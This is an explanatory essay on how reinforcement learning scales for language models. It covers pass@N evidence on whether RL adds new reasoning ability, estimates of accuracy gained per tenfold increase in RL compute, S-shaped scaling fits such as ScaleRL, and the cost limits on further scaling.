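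Testing the claim directly is difficult because nobody can give a model unlimited time. ARC Prize's remark that one could not "throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" may seem relevant, but ARC Prize was talking about training a bigger model on more data. Researchers usually approach the question with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt,

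pass@N = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that the model has a 0.5% chance of solving on each attempt adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@1024. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL raises the chance of solving one from 20% to 90% but reduces the chance of solving the other from 0.5% to zero. Pass@1 rises from about 10% to 45%, while pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

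*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded from such tests that current RL methods did not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the base model's abilities still limited what the trained model could do. A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is consistent with this. It used 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In this case RL made solutions the model could already produce more likely, although the paper also found that longer training brought a modest but real gain in reasoning.

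This may be because of the training formula. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so none has a positive advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may therefore learn nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from, and argues that a suitable training curriculum can overcome this limit.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that the result depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem, with the same maximum length before and after training. BoxNet, unlike the other tests in the table, is a planning task outside mathematics.

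| Model and test | Pass@1 before → after RL | Pass@1024 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
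| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Pass@1 rose in all six mathematics comparisons, but pass@1024 fell in five of them. On BoxNet, where the original models seldom succeeded, pass@1024 rose for both models. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67%.

The AIME changes are too small to support much. Qwen's fall on the 2024 test comes from two questions. In 1,024 attempts at each, the original model had answered one correctly three times and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would be right about once in 1,024 attempts, and those correct answers may have been luck. The evidence is stronger for one of the two questions that Qwen gained on the 2025 test, which it answered correctly 24 times after RL and not once before.

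RL can also make a model clearly worse at some problems. On one programming problem, the original Qwen model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while the version trained on mathematics and code never did, because all its programs ran too slowly. On another problem, however, the trained version succeeded 74 times and the original never did.

Cheng and colleagues explain both directions as a change in how often a model chooses each strategy. They compared 16 answers per question from before the mathematics training with 16 from after it. Qwen used fewer distinct strategies after training, 2.66 per question instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16. Those strategies may not be new, because the original model might have produced them in a larger sample. Their theory shows that training can raise pass@1024 by making rare strategies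 more common, without creating new ones.

The BoxNet result therefore doesn't prove that the original Qwen model could never solve the extra problems. The model's pass rate was still rising, from 30% at 256 attempts to 34% at 1,024. If it continued to gain four points with every fourfold increase in attempts, it would need roughly 400 times as many to reach 51%, which is practically impossible for most users.

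Repeated attempts are also an imperfect substitute for longer thinking. Each attempt starts from scratch, whereas a long chain of thought can build on earlier steps and correct them. On the other hand, pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if the model could not pick out the right answer from its 1,024 attempts.

The Berkeley training runs were smaller than DeepSeek's, let alone OpenAI's. Each covered about 1.6 million attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a much larger model. More training might change the results. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study, *ProRL*, in which prolonged RL increased the range of problems a model could solve.

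## How much does each tenfold increase in RL compute buy?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much accuracy improves with compute by comparing the slopes of o1's two charts. In the left chart, 100 times more RL compute raises AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. In the right chart, 100 times more test-time compute raises it from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, almost twice the gain from RL compute.

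At the RL rate of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the other slope, or 15 points, so he gets four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more. The 1.5-point difference in slope is hard to see on a small chart, but it more than doubles the estimate.

On a smaller scale, Ord's rule is that ten times more RL is worth about as much as three times more thinking.

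### Checking the rule against later models

The chart from OpenAI's o3 launch covers a wider range. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more RL compute, which is between the other two figures. The chart is only partly an independent check, since it uses another version of the same competition and o1 accounts for the first three orders of magnitude. The gain over the fourth also reflects everything else OpenAI changed between o1 and o3.

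Ord also compared how many tokens different models need for the same score. If his rule holds, o1 should need about three times as many as o3, and on OpenAI's chart it does. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the second comparison doesn't test the rule.

Evidence from outside the AIME appeared in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models' pretraining loss, which RL does not affect, with their general capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, measures capability with AECI, an internal Anthropic index based on many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

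| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 index points higher than GPT-4o, and o3, with ten times more RL than o1, scored another 6.5 points higher. Better pretraining probably explains little of o3's lead over o1, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from different evaluation settings. Thinking time may therefore differ between the models, so the 6.5-point gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

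### Why RL might scale more slowly

Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

That means RL needs a lot of compute, but if it needed more by a constant factor, the line would only shift to the right, without becoming less steep. Growing answer length could explain the slope. Suppose each attempt gets longer in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, the line is half as steep when plotted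 against compute. R1-Zero's responses did grow steadily during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's did.

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the progress between GPT generations. He assumed that the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute from one generation to the next improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute. By his estimate, RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain, so matching one generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

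This figure is much less certain than the comparison of slopes. In the Hex results that Irpan cited, 15 times more test-time compute replaced ten times more training. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training equals 225 times (15 × 15) more test-time compute, and the RL figure falls from a million to about 50,000.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI recommended treating the 10,000 figure with caution. The axes of o1's charts have no numbers, the slopes depend on few data points, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details outsiders can't see.

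Epoch AI also argued that RL methods had probably improved since o1 and o3. RL was a small part of the training bill for those models, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI cited ScaleRL, a training recipe from October 2025, as an example of a better method. Its curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

If OpenAI improved its slope by that much, from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point gain would take about 66 times more compute instead of 4,300 times more. But the ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than o1's or o3's training, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved anything similar.

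Epoch AI also objected to Ord's worry that users must keep paying for long chains of thought. It estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold per year. On FrontierMath, the cost of scoring about 27% fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

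Epoch AI notes that part of this decline may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. The decline mainly helps those who can wait. A developer who wants the best model today still has to choose between more RL and more thinking, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more thinking is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do.

### Where the straight line bends

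Ord and Epoch AI were both discussing the straight middle stretch of an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to measure the whole curve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) comparing RL methods, and combined the best choices into ScaleRL. They describe a training run with this formula:

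pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The table shows the share of the possible gain for two values of B.

| RL compute | Share of gain, B = 1 | Share of gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
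| 0.1 × Cmid | 9% | 1% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | over 99.9% |

With B = 1, the first two tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, and the third adds 8. A straight line through the earlier results would have predicted another 41. ScaleRL's B was about 2, which makes the gains shrink more suddenly.

The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. The formula predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same 50,000 hours. A forecast can therefore depend more on the choice of formula than on the data.

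The ceiling also depends on how the developer does RL. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Increasing the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much RL compute. These results support Epoch AI's view that o1's slope is not a fixed property of RL.

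OpenAI's o3 chart is much less steep than ScaleRL's curves. If AIME accuracy can range from about 10% to 100%, a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute implies a B of a little under 0.4. The chart is less steep possibly because it joins two models. A better training recipe for o3 could have kept accuracy rising after o1's had started to level off.

### How far ahead the trends can predict

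In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues used twice the compute they had used for the fit. On a logarithmic axis, doubling covers only 30% of the distance to a tenfold increase. Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the compute in their test with the Qwen model. They fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350.

The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps but then diverged, and neither was consistently better. Scores from the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those from the run that also included programming levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests and for average scores, but much less so for programming and planning.

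Cheng and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas closely approximate RL over a limited range. A straight line should therefore fit results like OpenAI's well whether or not a ceiling is near.

Meta has published a result similar to OpenAI's. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Accuracy also improved smoothly on problems outside the training set. This makes it less likely that the trend is specific to OpenAI, but steps are an imperfect measure of compute because a step takes more compute when the attempts are longer.

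Meta also penalised Muse Spark for thinking time during RL. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then scored higher by lengthening its answers again. More RL need not always lead to longer answers if the developer penalises length.

The gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute also depends on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved more with each tenfold increase in RL, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. For the smallest model in their comparison, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If these results hold for much larger models, a tenfold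 increase in RL would improve a new base model more than it would improve GPT-4o.

There may be no single law relating RL compute to performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, in game-like environments, the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow one straight line throughout training. It argues against the idea that any scaling law holds for every RL environment, although its agents were not language models.

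### The cost limit

Even if every tenfold increase in RL compute produced the same gain, the effect on total training compute would change. Early increases added little to the total because RL was a tiny part of it. If pretraining uses one unit of compute and RL uses r units, the total is 1 + r.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before → after | Total grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
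| 1% → 10% | 1.01 → 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% → 100% | 1.10 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 times | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 times | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

Ord thinks the step from o1 to o3 may have been like the first row, with 9% more total training compute improving performance as much as three times more thinking would. He estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, developers could no longer scale up RL without greatly increasing total training compute.

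It is hard to say how close OpenAI's RL compute was to its pretraining compute, because outside estimates differ even for DeepSeek, which published far more. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for R1, a related model with a different training process. RL could grow about 27 times before matching pretraining if the share is 3.75%, but only five times if it is 20%.

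RL can also become expensive before it uses as many operations as pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses only 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists other costs, including AI graders and the monitoring of models during training. The cost also depends on how long each task takes. In one Microsoft training run he cites, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes for software engineering. Ten times more compute therefore allows fewer than ten times as many attempts when a developer moves from mathematics to office work.

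The developer also needs suitable problems, which must get harder as the models improve. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task, and that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to making tasks and environments. ScaleRL used about 53,000 public mathematics problems. That many coding tasks at $5,000 each would cost about $265 million.

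### Did the slowdown come?

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of RL that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". That May, Epoch AI forecast that the rapid growth of RL compute would end within perhaps a year, and said that progress in reasoning models might slow down as well.

Lambert shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. From early 2024 to the end of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while RL and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections, and they probably include experiments as well as the training of released models. Once post-training takes 55% of all compute, its share can't even double, so further tenfold increases would have to come almost entirely from a larger total.

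Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed that it had used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

RL compute also did not keep growing tenfold every few months, at least in Anthropic's released models. Epoch AI's rough comparison with R1 put o3's RL at 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Tenfold growth every four months would have raised that to 6 × 10²⁷ by April 2026. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

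The forecast was therefore broadly right about compute, but the slowdown in capabilities that it said was possible did not happen. 机器之心 describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that scored well above the company's best public model. The new model's pretraining loss was also much lower, so RL does not explain the whole difference. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining also improved faster, with loss falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.
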